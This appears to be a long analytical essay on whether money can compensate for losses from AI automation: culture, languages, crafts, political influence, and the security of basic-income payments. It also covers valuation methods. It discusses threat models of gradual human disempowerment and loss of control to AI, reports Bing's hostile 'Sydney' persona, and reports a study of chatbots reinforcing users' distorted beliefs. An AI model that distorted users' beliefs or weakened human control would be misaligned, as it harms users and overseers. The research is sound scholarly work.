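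Cultural value, which includes beauty, spiritual meaning and a sense of identity, is hard to compensate with money. Throsby doubted that the amount people would pay could measure all of it. A theatre might be worth $2 million as a building, and its audiences might pay another $1 million to keep it. A payment of $3 million would cover the economic loss, but not all of the cultural loss if the theatre also matters to the town in ways that neither figure measures.

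Customs and languages last only while people practise them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this has protected people. In their account, recipes, songs, customs and beliefs are variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. All of them have needed human carriers, so a practice that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems can create culture and pass it on to each other, harmful variants could spread without that limit and develop much faster than people learn to resist them.

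Kulveit and colleagues describe an early example, "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users wrote about it, their posts became training data, and models from other companies could later reproduce its manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. Both people and models spread the persona, but people did most of the spreading because they found it fascinating.

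Relying on humans to pass on culture has never been a strong safeguard against harmful practices. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for about a thousand years without destroying the society that practised it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was imperfect, but they think it ruled out the worst practices.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that even if AI makes most of the culture, people with money will decide what sells. It argues that those who choose harmful culture will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. The essay concedes that culture will no longer have to keep people productive, which makes cultural evolution more frightening.

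The reply works best if ordinary people have money to spend. A generous basic income would therefore help culture somewhat by letting everyone pay for the songs and films they like. But markets respond to total spending, and 2,000 speakers of a small language can't outbid a global audience. Copying successful people is also slow, because it may take twenty years to see how a childhood spent with AI friends affects someone, and by then most children may have had that kind of childhood.

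Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that people might not notice the loss, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge it. The compensation formula would then give zero. Taken too far, though, this argument would count any change of taste as a loss, including the one that ended foot-binding.

### Whether AI narrows writing and ideas

One possible cultural loss is that AI makes people's work more alike. In a 2024 study, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them use story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative and better written, especially when the writer was not very creative to begin with. But those stories also resembled one another more, so AI helped individual writers while making the collection less varied.

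The narrowing can favour one culture over another. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write with or without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans and included less detail specific to their own culture.

However, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found that seeing many AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied, although individual ideas were no more creative. They showed more than 800 people a mix of human and AI ideas before asking for their own. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 in short tasks. People who ask the same model the same question will get similar answers, but companies could train models to vary their answers more, and users could ask for variety.

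The number of AI systems may also matter. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues show theoretically that replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes people learn less well about at least one subject. Variety could therefore decline even if each answer from the single system were excellent.

AI-generated work is probably a good substitute for much of what most people now read and watch, and a wider choice may outweigh some sameness among the works. It is a poorer substitute for a literary scene, where writers learn from each other's differences.

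### Reviving languages and crafts

AI can also help cultures that were already in trouble. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media built speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. It asked the community for recordings, and volunteers read out more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Such software can transcribe old broadcasts of native speakers, and learners can practise with it when no speaker is nearby.

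The volunteers could do this because people had worked for decades to make sure the language still had speakers. From 1982, Māori communities set up "language nests", preschools where older speakers talked to small children only in te reo. AI could help such a child practise at home, but it can't give her grandparents who speak the language or a reason to use it with her friends. For people who speak a dying language now, neither money nor AI seems to be a substitute for other speakers, though both can help more people learn it.

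Money can do more for crafts, if it pays for practice. The Japanese rebuild the shrine at Ise every twenty years, at enormous expense, though the old buildings could stand for longer. Each rebuilding lets young carpenters learn from people who worked on the last one. If the same money had gone to the carpenters as compensation for the end of their trade, they would have lived comfortably, but nobody in Japan would be able to build the shrine.

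## Political influence and the security of the payment

Paying carpenters to practise, or a bookkeeper to make up for her lost job, works only as long as someone keeps paying. Citizens can usually make sure the payments continue, because they can vote out a government that breaks its promises, and strike or protest if it ignores the vote. People don't need friends or a craft to keep receiving a monthly payment, but they may need political influence, which makes it different from the other things they may lose to AI.

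### The shifted burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that compensation can weaken the people who receive it. In their scenario, AI takes over most paid work, so the government collects less tax from workers. It taxes AI profits instead and uses some of the money to support people who have lost their wages. But a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy or win their consent, and citizens who live on its payments have more reason to fear it. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden, because people who turn to the state for protection from economic loss end up depending on a government that no longer needs them.

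Suppose the bookkeeper paid $12,000 a year in tax on her old salary. The government would have lost that money if she had emigrated, but once it pays her $50,000 a year, it saves that amount if she leaves. The government also used to gain from educating her daughter well, because the daughter would grow up to pay tax, but now the school is only a cost.

AI could also predict unrest early and replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to suppress it. A government could then cut the payment with little to fear from protesters.

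People who live on public money can still have political power. Pensioners in rich democracies live on it, and politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners have allies among workers, who pay the taxes and expect to retire one day. If nearly everyone lived on the payment, its recipients could win any election, but they would have no economic leverage over a government that ignored the result.

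### Oil states

Governments that depend on oil revenue come closest to this situation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the "intelligence curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's hypothesis that AI could affect advanced economies as oil may have affected some exporters. Under this hypothesis, owners could produce wealth with hardly any workers, and democracy and civil liberties would suffer.

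The evidence on oil and democracy is disputed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that many of these countries had been undemocratic before they found oil. They followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered that the harm appears only from about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil fields from foreign companies and begun to keep most of the profits. If they are right, the harm depends less on oil itself than on whether the government gets the money, and every plan to pay people out of AI profits gives the government a lot of money.

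Comparisons within one country avoid some of these difficulties. Luis Martínez found that, in Colombian towns, extra revenue from local taxes improved public services more than the same amount in oil royalties. This is consistent with the idea that people have more reason to watch how a government spends money it took from them.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI systems on the output they generate, overstates the comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman by claiming that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Venezuela's economy has collapsed, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries that give their citizens free schooling and healthcare. Saudi and Omani citizens have little say in how the state runs, so their position is closer to relative disempowerment than to poverty.

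Fear of unrest has helped to keep Saudi citizens comfortable. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, wages and benefits. A government with automated police might have decided that it did not need to spend the money.

Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, saves the proceeds in a fund worth around $2 trillion, and aims to spend only the fund's expected return. That spending covers only about a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from ordinary taxes on people and businesses. Norway is therefore good evidence that a state can handle a windfall well while it still needs its people's work and taxes, but it isn't evidence of what happens when a state needs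 neither.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's record is more useful because the state pays people directly. Voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and residents have received an equal yearly dividend since 1982 (Bohrer, 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). A law set the dividend amount using a formula linked to the fund's performance.

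In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Alaska's legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for Permanent Fund dividends, and Governor Bill Walker cut this to about $696 million. Residents received $1,022 each, about half what they had expected, according to the ruling in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017). A state senator and two former legislators sued to restore the rest. The Alaska Supreme Court decided that the fund's income was "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes", according to *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* in the Juneau Empire. Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not what the fund earns, so politicians now set the dividend every year.

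In 2025, Alaska's legislators set the Permanent Fund dividend at $1,000, when the old formula would have given about $3,800. After inflation, that was the lowest dividend ever, according to *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (Sabbatini, 2026). The basic amount was $1,000 again in 2026, with $200 added because the Iran war had raised oil prices.

The politicians had a budgetary reason for paying a smaller dividend. The 2025 dividend of $1,000 per person cost $685 million, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). At $3,800 each, it would have cost about $2.6 billion, slightly more than the state's education and health departments combined. The fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations, so Alaskans have given up part of their cheques for public services, and many may prefer that. Voters also still have some influence over the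 payment, as legislators since 2020 have approved larger dividends in election years.

Nobody lives on the Alaska dividend, and people would surely fight harder for a whole income. But Alaskans have a working democracy, independent courts and a law that sets the dividend formula, and they still received about a quarter of what the formula provided for. The dividend shrank because the state used the money for other purposes. The fund itself is in good health, and was worth $86.3 billion in February 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026).

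### Whether people would keep control anyway

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the first step of the argument, that people lose their economic power along with their wages. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, the income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earned wages, competition might drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. If AI systems still earned a lot, people could tax that income at more than 50%. People would also remain the customers, so their purchases would still steer the economy and the culture.

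Davidson also points out that a few dozen people run the governments and companies that lead in AI. If their AI systems are well aligned, meaning that the systems tell the truth and act in their users' interests, these people would hear in advance that they were about to lose control of the state. They would then have a strong reason to compete less fiercely, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

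This is a strong reply to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it does little to reassure someone who lives on a payment. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to have influence, and that states may lose their reason to serve everyone else. The bookkeeper's income is not obviously safer if a few dozen powerful people control it than if AI systems do.

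Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts that even the owners of capital are secure. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed a great deal of capital. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocrats had become relatively unimportant. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital that grew much faster than farmland. Much of the growth came from new firms, which are hard to invest in early, and founders kept part of the gains because investors couldn't tell how much a new business would be worth.

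Suppose people own $100 trillion of existing assets, which grow by 3% a year, and own none of the $1 trillion of new AI businesses, which grow by 10% a year. After 70 years the two are worth about the same. People's assets are then worth almost eight times as much as at the start, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 99% to about half.

Readers of Millidge's essay disagreed about what the history of the aristocrats shows. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, which suggests that money can outlast power. Another replied with a list of rulers who lost both money and power, including the French royal family and the Ottoman caliphate. A third thought that strongly aligned AI would keep most capital in human hands, much as the aristocrats would have kept theirs if industrialists and workers had all been devoted to making them richer. Davidson's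 optimism depends on the same assumption about alignment.

Most people don't start with an aristocrat's wealth, though. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, notes that some of the best returns come from private companies that ordinary savers can't easily invest in but the sultan of Oman can. He concludes that under full automation, a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

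### Whether the money is there

Even if society could afford a payment, someone might be able to stop it. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates that AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation for its profits to give every American adult $12,000 a year, which would cost about 11% of GDP. If the public's share of AI profits rose from 15% to a third, the threshold would fall to about three times. Depending on how fast AI improves, it would cross the higher threshold between 2028 and 2052.

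The higher threshold is inconsistent with the model's own budget equation. The public gets 14.5% of what is left of AI income after running costs, which take at least half. That is at most 7.25% of AI income, so raising 11% of GDP would require AI income of about 150% of GDP, which is impossible. With a public share of one third, AI income would have to be two thirds of GDP, and with a share of one half, 44%. All capital now earns about a third of GDP. A basic income of this size therefore looks affordable in a highly automated economy, but only if the public takes a much larger share of this income than it does today.

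Nayebi also finds that the payment is easier to fund when a few companies dominate AI, because they make larger profits. But this dominance would make the payment less secure, because a government that got most of its income from two or three companies would find it hard to refuse their demands.

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out which taxes would still raise money. In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

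(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)),

where *a* is capital's share of income and *e* measures how strongly working hours respond to pay. If *e* is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40% to 90%, the maximum falls from 46% of output to under 10%. Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to taxes on consumption, and estimate that a rate of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes.

Consumption taxes also fail if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything in more AI. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital itself. Taking more today leaves less to grow and be taxed later, which they compare to harvesting from a growing tree. In their simplest case, the best rate is about 4% a year, the rate at which people discount the future. It rises to about 11% with faster growth and a stronger preference for steady consumption over time.

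Governments also have to be able to tax the income from AI. AI profits can move abroad, unlike Norway's oil fields. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where a foreign company runs the AI and takes its profits home as licence fees. In the model, a corporate tax raises almost nothing in the long run, though a levy on AI revenue works better. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend taxing AI revenue, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to avoid the measures that cost them more.

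These calculations show how a government could raise the money, on the assumption that it wants to hand the money out. The shifted burden puts that assumption in doubt.

### Promises to workers hurt by trade

Economists have long used the Kaldor-Hicks test to defend free trade. In 1962 the United States promised the losers actual compensation by setting up Trade Adjustment Assistance to retrain and support workers who lost their jobs to imports. The conditions were so strict that no worker qualified until 1969.

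When Chinese imports surged decades later, Trade Adjustment Assistance provided little of the extra government support. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that for every extra $1,000 of imports per worker in an area, total government benefits rose by about $58 a head, of which only about 23 cents came from the programme. But it could work well for the workers it reached. Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose cases went to lenient officials with those whose cases went to strict ones, and found that those who got into the programme earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years.

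The US Congress tended to renew or expand Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helps workers who lose their jobs to imports, when a president wanted votes for new trade deals, as in 1974, 2002 and 2015. In 2022, with no such deal to pass, it let the programme lapse. This suggests that compensation lasts while the people who pay it need something from the people who receive it. But workers hurt by imports were a small minority, whereas people who lose their wages to AI could be a majority, which would make them much harder to ignore as long as elections decide who governs.

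### Claims that are harder to withdraw

*Position* proposes that governments tax AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but a later government can repeal a tax, and Alaska's politicians stopped following a formula while it was still law.

Shares are harder to take away than a payment from the budget, because a government would have to seize property instead of passing a smaller budget. Korinek and Lockwood add that shares work as insurance, since they pay most if AI does well, which is also when wages are likely to fall. But people can sell shares. IPPR's *Owning the Future* finds that Britain's privatisations of the 1980s, which were meant to create a "shareholder democracy", led to more concentrated ownership. By the time of that report, the wealthiest tenth of households owned almost 70% of financial wealth. A rule against selling would prevent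 shares from becoming concentrated in this way, but it would also stop people from using them to raise money in an emergency.

The shares now on offer are also small. Suppose the leading AI companies were worth $10 trillion and gave 5% of their shares to a fund for 260 million American adults. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each adult would get about $77 a year. To pay each adult $12,000 a year on the same terms, the companies would have to be worth about $1,560 trillion.

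Such a share would give each person some income but almost no influence, since it would amount to about one five-billionth of the companies. A fund that voted all its shares together would have more influence, especially if citizens elected its board. With 5% of the shares, it could ask awkward questions at annual meetings. With a third, it could often block major decisions, unless the founders had kept shares with extra votes. Cash and small private shareholdings replace only income, but voting rights over a large fund could replace some of the influence that people lose, by giving them a say in the companies the state depends on.

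A constitution can protect a fund or a payment from an ordinary budget vote. If Alaska wrote its dividend formula into its constitution, as some residents want, a governor could no longer veto the money. But courts rely on officials and police to carry out their rulings. If machines that only the government controls do those jobs, a judge who rules against the government may have nobody to enforce the decision. Dividing the payment among a national fund, local funds and privately owned shares would help somewhat, because no single payer could cut off a person's whole income.

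All these arrangements are easier to win while governments and companies still need people. Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI may cause major social disruption, as may the technology itself. If the expectation causes disruption early enough, people may make their demands while strikes still give them leverage. If they waited until the payment was first cut, they would be bargaining from a weaker position.

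### Influence as a means and for its own sake

Davidson thinks it matters whether decisions are good for people, not whether people make them. Politicians are often selfish and badly informed, and well-aligned AI might govern much better. Every citizen could also have an AI system to represent her interests. He argues that refusing to hand over control could then be a grave mistake.

On this view, political influence is a means of protecting people, and anything that protects them equally well can replace it. The loss of protection can also be valued in money. Suppose the bookkeeper discounts the future at 3% a year and, without influence, faces a 2% chance each year that the government will permanently cancel her $50,000. The government would have to pay her roughly $85,000 a year to match the expected value of a secure $50,000. But the extra $35,000 would be just as easy to cancel, and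 the government would be more tempted to cut a larger payment. Reducing the 2% risk would help her more than raising the payment.

People can also delegate a decision without losing the power to take it back. A patient who lets a surgeon operate, for example, can still change surgeons. Davidson's argument is a good reason to let AI systems make decisions once they have proved reliable, but not to give up the power to overrule or replace them. People would need that power most if they had misjudged the systems' alignment.

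Other people want influence for its own sake. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a blogger's description of the best case as a "much richer Norway", where everyone lives well but people without a lot of capital can no longer affect the wider world. For someone who wants to be one of the people who decide, neither a secure income nor a wiser government replaces that influence. In Goodin's terms, the money displaces that end.

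The price of a single vote can be far below what self-government is worth to the voter, because one vote almost never changes a result. Suppose each of a million citizens would need $10,000 a year to accept the end of self-government, but might sell her own vote for $100 a year. Someone could then buy all the votes for $100 million a year, although the citizens would need $10 billion a year to make up for losing self-government. So the fact that many people don't bother to vote doesn't show that they would accept very little for their political influence.

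## How to measure what money cannot replace

A government that based its payment on the price people would accept for a single vote would pay far too little for the loss of self-government. Researchers have four main ways to measure what a loss means to people. They can ask people to put a price on it, infer a price from people's life satisfaction, include the lost good in national wealth accounts, or track the good itself without converting it into money.

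### Paying to keep a good and accepting money to lose it

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to keep a good, and willingness to accept is the least she would take to lose it. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Hanemann, 1991) showed that the gap between them can be anything from zero to infinity, although economists had expected the two sums to be close. The gap depends on how strongly demand for the good rises with income, relative to how easily other goods can replace it (the elasticity of substitution), so it widens as substitutes disappear.

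A person's income limits what she can pay to prevent a loss, but not how much compensation she can ask for to accept it. Suppose that in the welfare formula she starts with 1 unit of bought goods and 1 unit of a social good, weighted equally. At any elasticity of substitution, she would pay up to half her income to stop the social good from halving, because losing half of either is equally bad for her. To accept the loss, she would need extra income equal to about two thirds of her current income at an elasticity of 2 and all of it at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, no finite sum would be enough.

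The table shows how many times larger her willingness to accept is than her willingness to pay.

| Share of the social good lost | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.34 | 2 | No limit |

In this example, her willingness to pay doesn't show whether money can replace the good, and her willingness to accept shows little if the loss is small. A researcher looking for an irreplaceable good should therefore ask about losses of several sizes and check whether the price people demand rises steeply until no amount would be enough.

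Shogren, Shin and colleagues (1994), in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, tested Hanemann's idea on 142 students with real goods and money. Some students received a small sweet and bid to trade it for a full-size candy bar. Others received the bar and said how much money they would accept to trade it for the sweet. In the first round, the first group offered an average of 40 cents and the second asked for 51. By the fifth round, the averages were 39 and 37 cents, which is no real difference.

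The students then bid on lunches. Some had an ordinary meal, with the usual small risk of food poisoning, and could bid for one that a laboratory had screened. Others started with the screened meal. In the sessions about the bacterium *Campylobacter*, the first group would pay 86 cents for the safer meal, while the second wanted $3.03 to give it up, even after nearly twenty rounds and an explanation of the risk. This fits Hanemann's prediction, because health, unlike a candy bar, has no close substitute in shops.

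### Other reasons for the gap

*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) covers 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites. On average, people demanded about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay for it, though the median ratio was 2.6. The ratio was highest for public goods and for health and safety, lower for ordinary purchases such as mugs, and lowest for things close to money. Later meta-analyses found average ratios closer to 3 for all goods and 6 for environmental goods.

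The order of the goods fits Hanemann's explanation, but the ratios are too large for it. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2000) shows this with a relation that Robert Sugden derived. Suppose a student would pay at most $2 for a mug but would sell one for no less than $6. Selling it for $6 would leave her exactly as well off as keeping it, so she would then pay up to $6 to get it back. Being $6 richer would therefore raise what she would pay for a mug by $4, or 67 cents for each extra dollar, an implausibly large effect of income.

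Across all the goods in the collection, the gaps between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to give it up imply that people would spend 86 cents of each extra dollar on whichever good the researcher asked about. When researchers compare richer and poorer people directly, income makes far less difference than that. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) also found that offering a substitute narrowed the gap but did not close it. Poor substitution therefore cannot fully explain the gap.

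Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, is one possible reason people demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates and found that losses weigh about twice as much as gains. Loss aversion could therefore lead people to demand twice as much as they would pay, even for something they can easily replace. But *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested 4,000 American adults with lotteries and found little evidence that the gap between the two amounts was related to loss aversion.

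The two explanations differ in their predictions for large losses. *Loss of Substitutability* argues that when a good has no close substitute, standard theory implies infinite compensation, whereas loss aversion implies a finite sum. If loss aversion doubled the price, the ratio would be about 2 for losses of any size. If the lack of substitutes were the cause, the ratio would start near 1 and rise with the size of the loss, as it does in the table. Most studies cover only one size of loss, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

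Bad surveys may also create gaps between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. In the first round of the lunch experiment, students facing the *Salmonella* risk wanted an average of $8,029 to give up the safer meal, presumably because one or two of them named enormous sums. By the last rounds, the average was $1.62. *Revisiting the Gap* (Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues, 2020) used a more careful design to value wetlands in northern Quebec. Each person answered one yes-or-no question, framed as an advisory referendum. Among people who thought their answers had at least a moderate chance of influencing the government, the ratio of what they would accept to what they would pay was only 1.0 to 1.2.

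This is good evidence that some of the older gaps came from people who didn't take the question seriously. It doesn't show that money can replace wetlands, because the survey covered only one region's wetlands, and ratios for modest losses are close to 1 at any elasticity. Better design doesn't always shrink the gap. Horowitz and McConnell found higher ratios with methods that gave people a reason to answer honestly.

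These averages may leave out the answers that matter most. Some studies that asked people to name their own price excluded anyone who said they would not accept the trade on any terms. Horowitz and McConnell left out one study of this kind because 81% of its answers were refusals. Refusals make an average hard to calculate, but they could be the best sign that no sum is enough. Researchers should count them, and should offer very large sums before recording one (Jacobs's survey stopped at 120% of salary). They should also ask why people refuse, since some do so because the offer insults them or because they don't trust the payer.

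The choice between the two questions depends on whether residents have a right to what they would lose. If they do, the company should have to offer what they would accept; otherwise, they must pay to keep it. Horowitz and McConnell estimate, very roughly, that if the ratio of what people would accept to what they would pay is 7, the public would preserve seven times as much land if it owned the development rights than if it had to buy them. Vossler and colleagues note that researchers mostly ask what people would pay even where people already have the right, which makes losses look smaller. The difference could be very large for someone living on a guaranteed income, because she could pay little to keep her influence over the government.

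### Inferring a price from life satisfaction

People find it hard to put a price on friendship, but they can easily say how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Economists compare how much a loss lowers that score with how much extra income raises it. They usually write satisfaction as

*S* = *a* + *b* · ln(*y*) − *d* · *L*,

where *y* is income and *L* is 1 for people who have suffered the loss and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient *b* measures the effect of income, *d* measures the effect of the loss, and *a* is a constant. A payment *C* restores the old score if *b* · ln((*y* + *C*)/*y*) = *d*, which gives

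*C* = *y* · (e^(*d*/*b*) − 1).

For small losses, *C* as a share of income is roughly the ratio of the coefficients, *d*/*b*.

*Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed working-age men in West Germany from 1984 to 1989. Life satisfaction fell by an average of 1.19 points among men who went from a job to unemployment, and rose by 1.12 among those who found work again. Because the survey followed the same men over time, most of the fall can't be due to unhappy people being more likely to lose their jobs. The same economists' discussion paper *Unemployment* attributed 85% to 93% of the harm to something other than lost income. *Happiness and Unemployment* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1995) concluded that income support does very little to reduce the harm.

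In *Putting a price tag on friends, relatives, and neighbours* (2008), the economist Nattavudh Powdthavee used a British survey to estimate that seeing other people more often is worth up to £85,000 a year, several times what most people in Britain earned.

Sums this large may say more about the effect of income than about friends. Suppose a loss lowers satisfaction by 0.6 points for someone with an income of $50,000. The payment she needs depends heavily on *b*:

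| Effect of income (*b*) | Yearly payment needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 | $47,000 |
| 0.6 | $86,000 |
| 0.3 | $319,000 |

Studies can easily underestimate *b*. People misreport their incomes, and those who earn more often work longer hours, which offsets some of the benefit. Studies that follow the same people over time rely on year-to-year changes in income, and a one-off bonus does less for someone's life than a permanent rise. When economists separated lasting income from temporary changes in the German survey, the extra income needed to make up for unemployment fell from 344% to a still large 97%.

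A pay rise makes someone happier partly because it puts her ahead of her neighbours. If AI companies paid everyone the same dividend, nobody would get ahead, so each dollar might raise happiness less than it does in these studies. The low values of *b* could therefore be more accurate for a universal payment, even if they are wrong for a single worker's compensation.

The formula can't identify an irreplaceable good, whatever the value of *b*, because the logarithm of income rises without limit and so some payment always restores the old score. To test for irreplaceability, researchers would have to let the effect of income differ between people who have suffered the loss and people who haven't. If unemployed people's satisfaction levelled off below that of employed people, however rich they were, no payment would be enough. Some German evidence suggests this doesn't happen, since unemployed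 people who could still afford what they needed may not have become less satisfied at all. But few unemployed people are very rich, so the data can't show much about the effect of very large payments.

A satisfaction score can also miss part of the harm, such as the depression that cash did not relieve in the refugee camps. And if a loss affects a whole country at once, as a decline in democracy would, researchers have no unaffected group there to use for comparison.

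### Adding everything up as wealth

A government could try to judge whether its country's gains from AI outweigh the losses by using inclusive wealth accounts, which add up produced capital, people's skills and health, and natural resources, each valued at an estimated shadow price. These accounts usually leave out trust. In 2016 the economists Kirk Hamilton and John Helliwell and the sociologist Michael Woolcock estimated how much it would add. They used life-satisfaction surveys to estimate how much extra income would raise life satisfaction as much as a rise in the share of people who trust others, then converted these yearly amounts into a stock of wealth. They estimated that trust made up about 12% of total wealth in Latin America and 28% in the rich countries of the OECD.

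These figures help finance ministries take trust into account, but they depend on the same uncertain estimate of income's effect. For small changes, halving that estimate doubles the monetary value assigned to trust.

Adding stocks at fixed prices causes a deeper problem, because it treats them as perfect substitutes. Suppose a country starts with 100 units of capital and 100 units of trust, each with a price of 1. AI then triples its capital to 300, while trust falls to 40. At the original prices, wealth rises by 70%, from 200 to 340. If the welfare formula gives capital and trust equal weights, welfare rises by 40% when the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, but falls by 29% when it is 0.5. The account shows the same 70% gain in both cases.

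Accountants can let the price of trust rise as trust grows scarce, but how far it should rise depends on the elasticity of substitution between trust and capital, which is in dispute. At an elasticity of 0.5, a unit of trust would end up worth 56 units of capital, and the account would show a heavy loss. At an elasticity of 2, it would be worth less than 3, and the account would still show a gain.

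Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Substitutability, Relative Price Changes and the Uplifting of Public Natural Capital*, make this correction for nature. The World Bank's accounts adjust the value of a hectare of forest over time only for inflation. Allowing for growing scarcity over a century raises the value of forests' non-timber benefits by 57%. The correction for public natural capital in general is 100% to 170%. Using more surveys than in their 2023 version, they now put the elasticity for nature at about 1.25, down from 1.7, but nobody has a comparable figure for trust.

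Wealth accounts are better at detecting a loss of welfare than at ruling one out. If total wealth falls when measured at the starting prices, and those prices were right, then welfare has fallen whatever the elasticity of substitution. This is because measuring at fixed prices treats different kinds of wealth as perfect substitutes, which is the most generous assumption possible. A country whose total wealth doesn't fall may still have lost something that its new wealth can't replace.

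### Tracking the good itself

The remaining option is to measure each good in its own units rather than in money, and to set a minimum level for it. A language can be measured by the number of children who speak it, and a profession by its number of trainees. A fall in either number would still be visible if wealth grew elsewhere.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of this kind for gradual disempowerment:

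- **Economy:** the shares of national income that go to labour and to AI, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Culture:** the proportion of popular works that people mostly create, and how many people have close relationships with AI and how deep these are.
- **Politics:** how complex laws have become, what part AI plays in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and how well elections and other democratic procedures still influence what happens.

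Most of these indicators measure how much AI does rather than how little influence people have. For example, labour's share of income could fall because people have chosen to work less, and laws were hard to understand long before anyone used AI to write them. The indicators also have no minimum acceptable levels, and Kulveit and colleagues list the search for critical thresholds as a task for future research.

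Much of the data doesn't exist yet. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) reports that there are no comparable worldwide figures on which tasks firms delegate to AI or how often people override it. Even with such figures, a low override rate could mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. An agency could find out which by planting 50 wrong decisions among 1,000 benefit claims. If its officials caught 45, they would still control the process, but if they caught only five, their power to overrule the AI would be merely formal.

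An indicator that measures a good in its own units can't show whether money could replace it. A fall in the number of people who can do accounts by hand looks just as alarming on a chart as a fall in the number who can run an election. Setting a floor makes sense only after someone has used the criteria for a critical stock to establish that the good is critical. The indicator then shows when the stock is getting close to that floor.

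### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure disempowerment directly. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. To protect users' privacy, an AI model rated the conversations and summarised the patterns.

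Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In a severe case, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, or a user might let it make decisions in many parts of her life.

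| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken an action that didn't fit her values | 0.018% |

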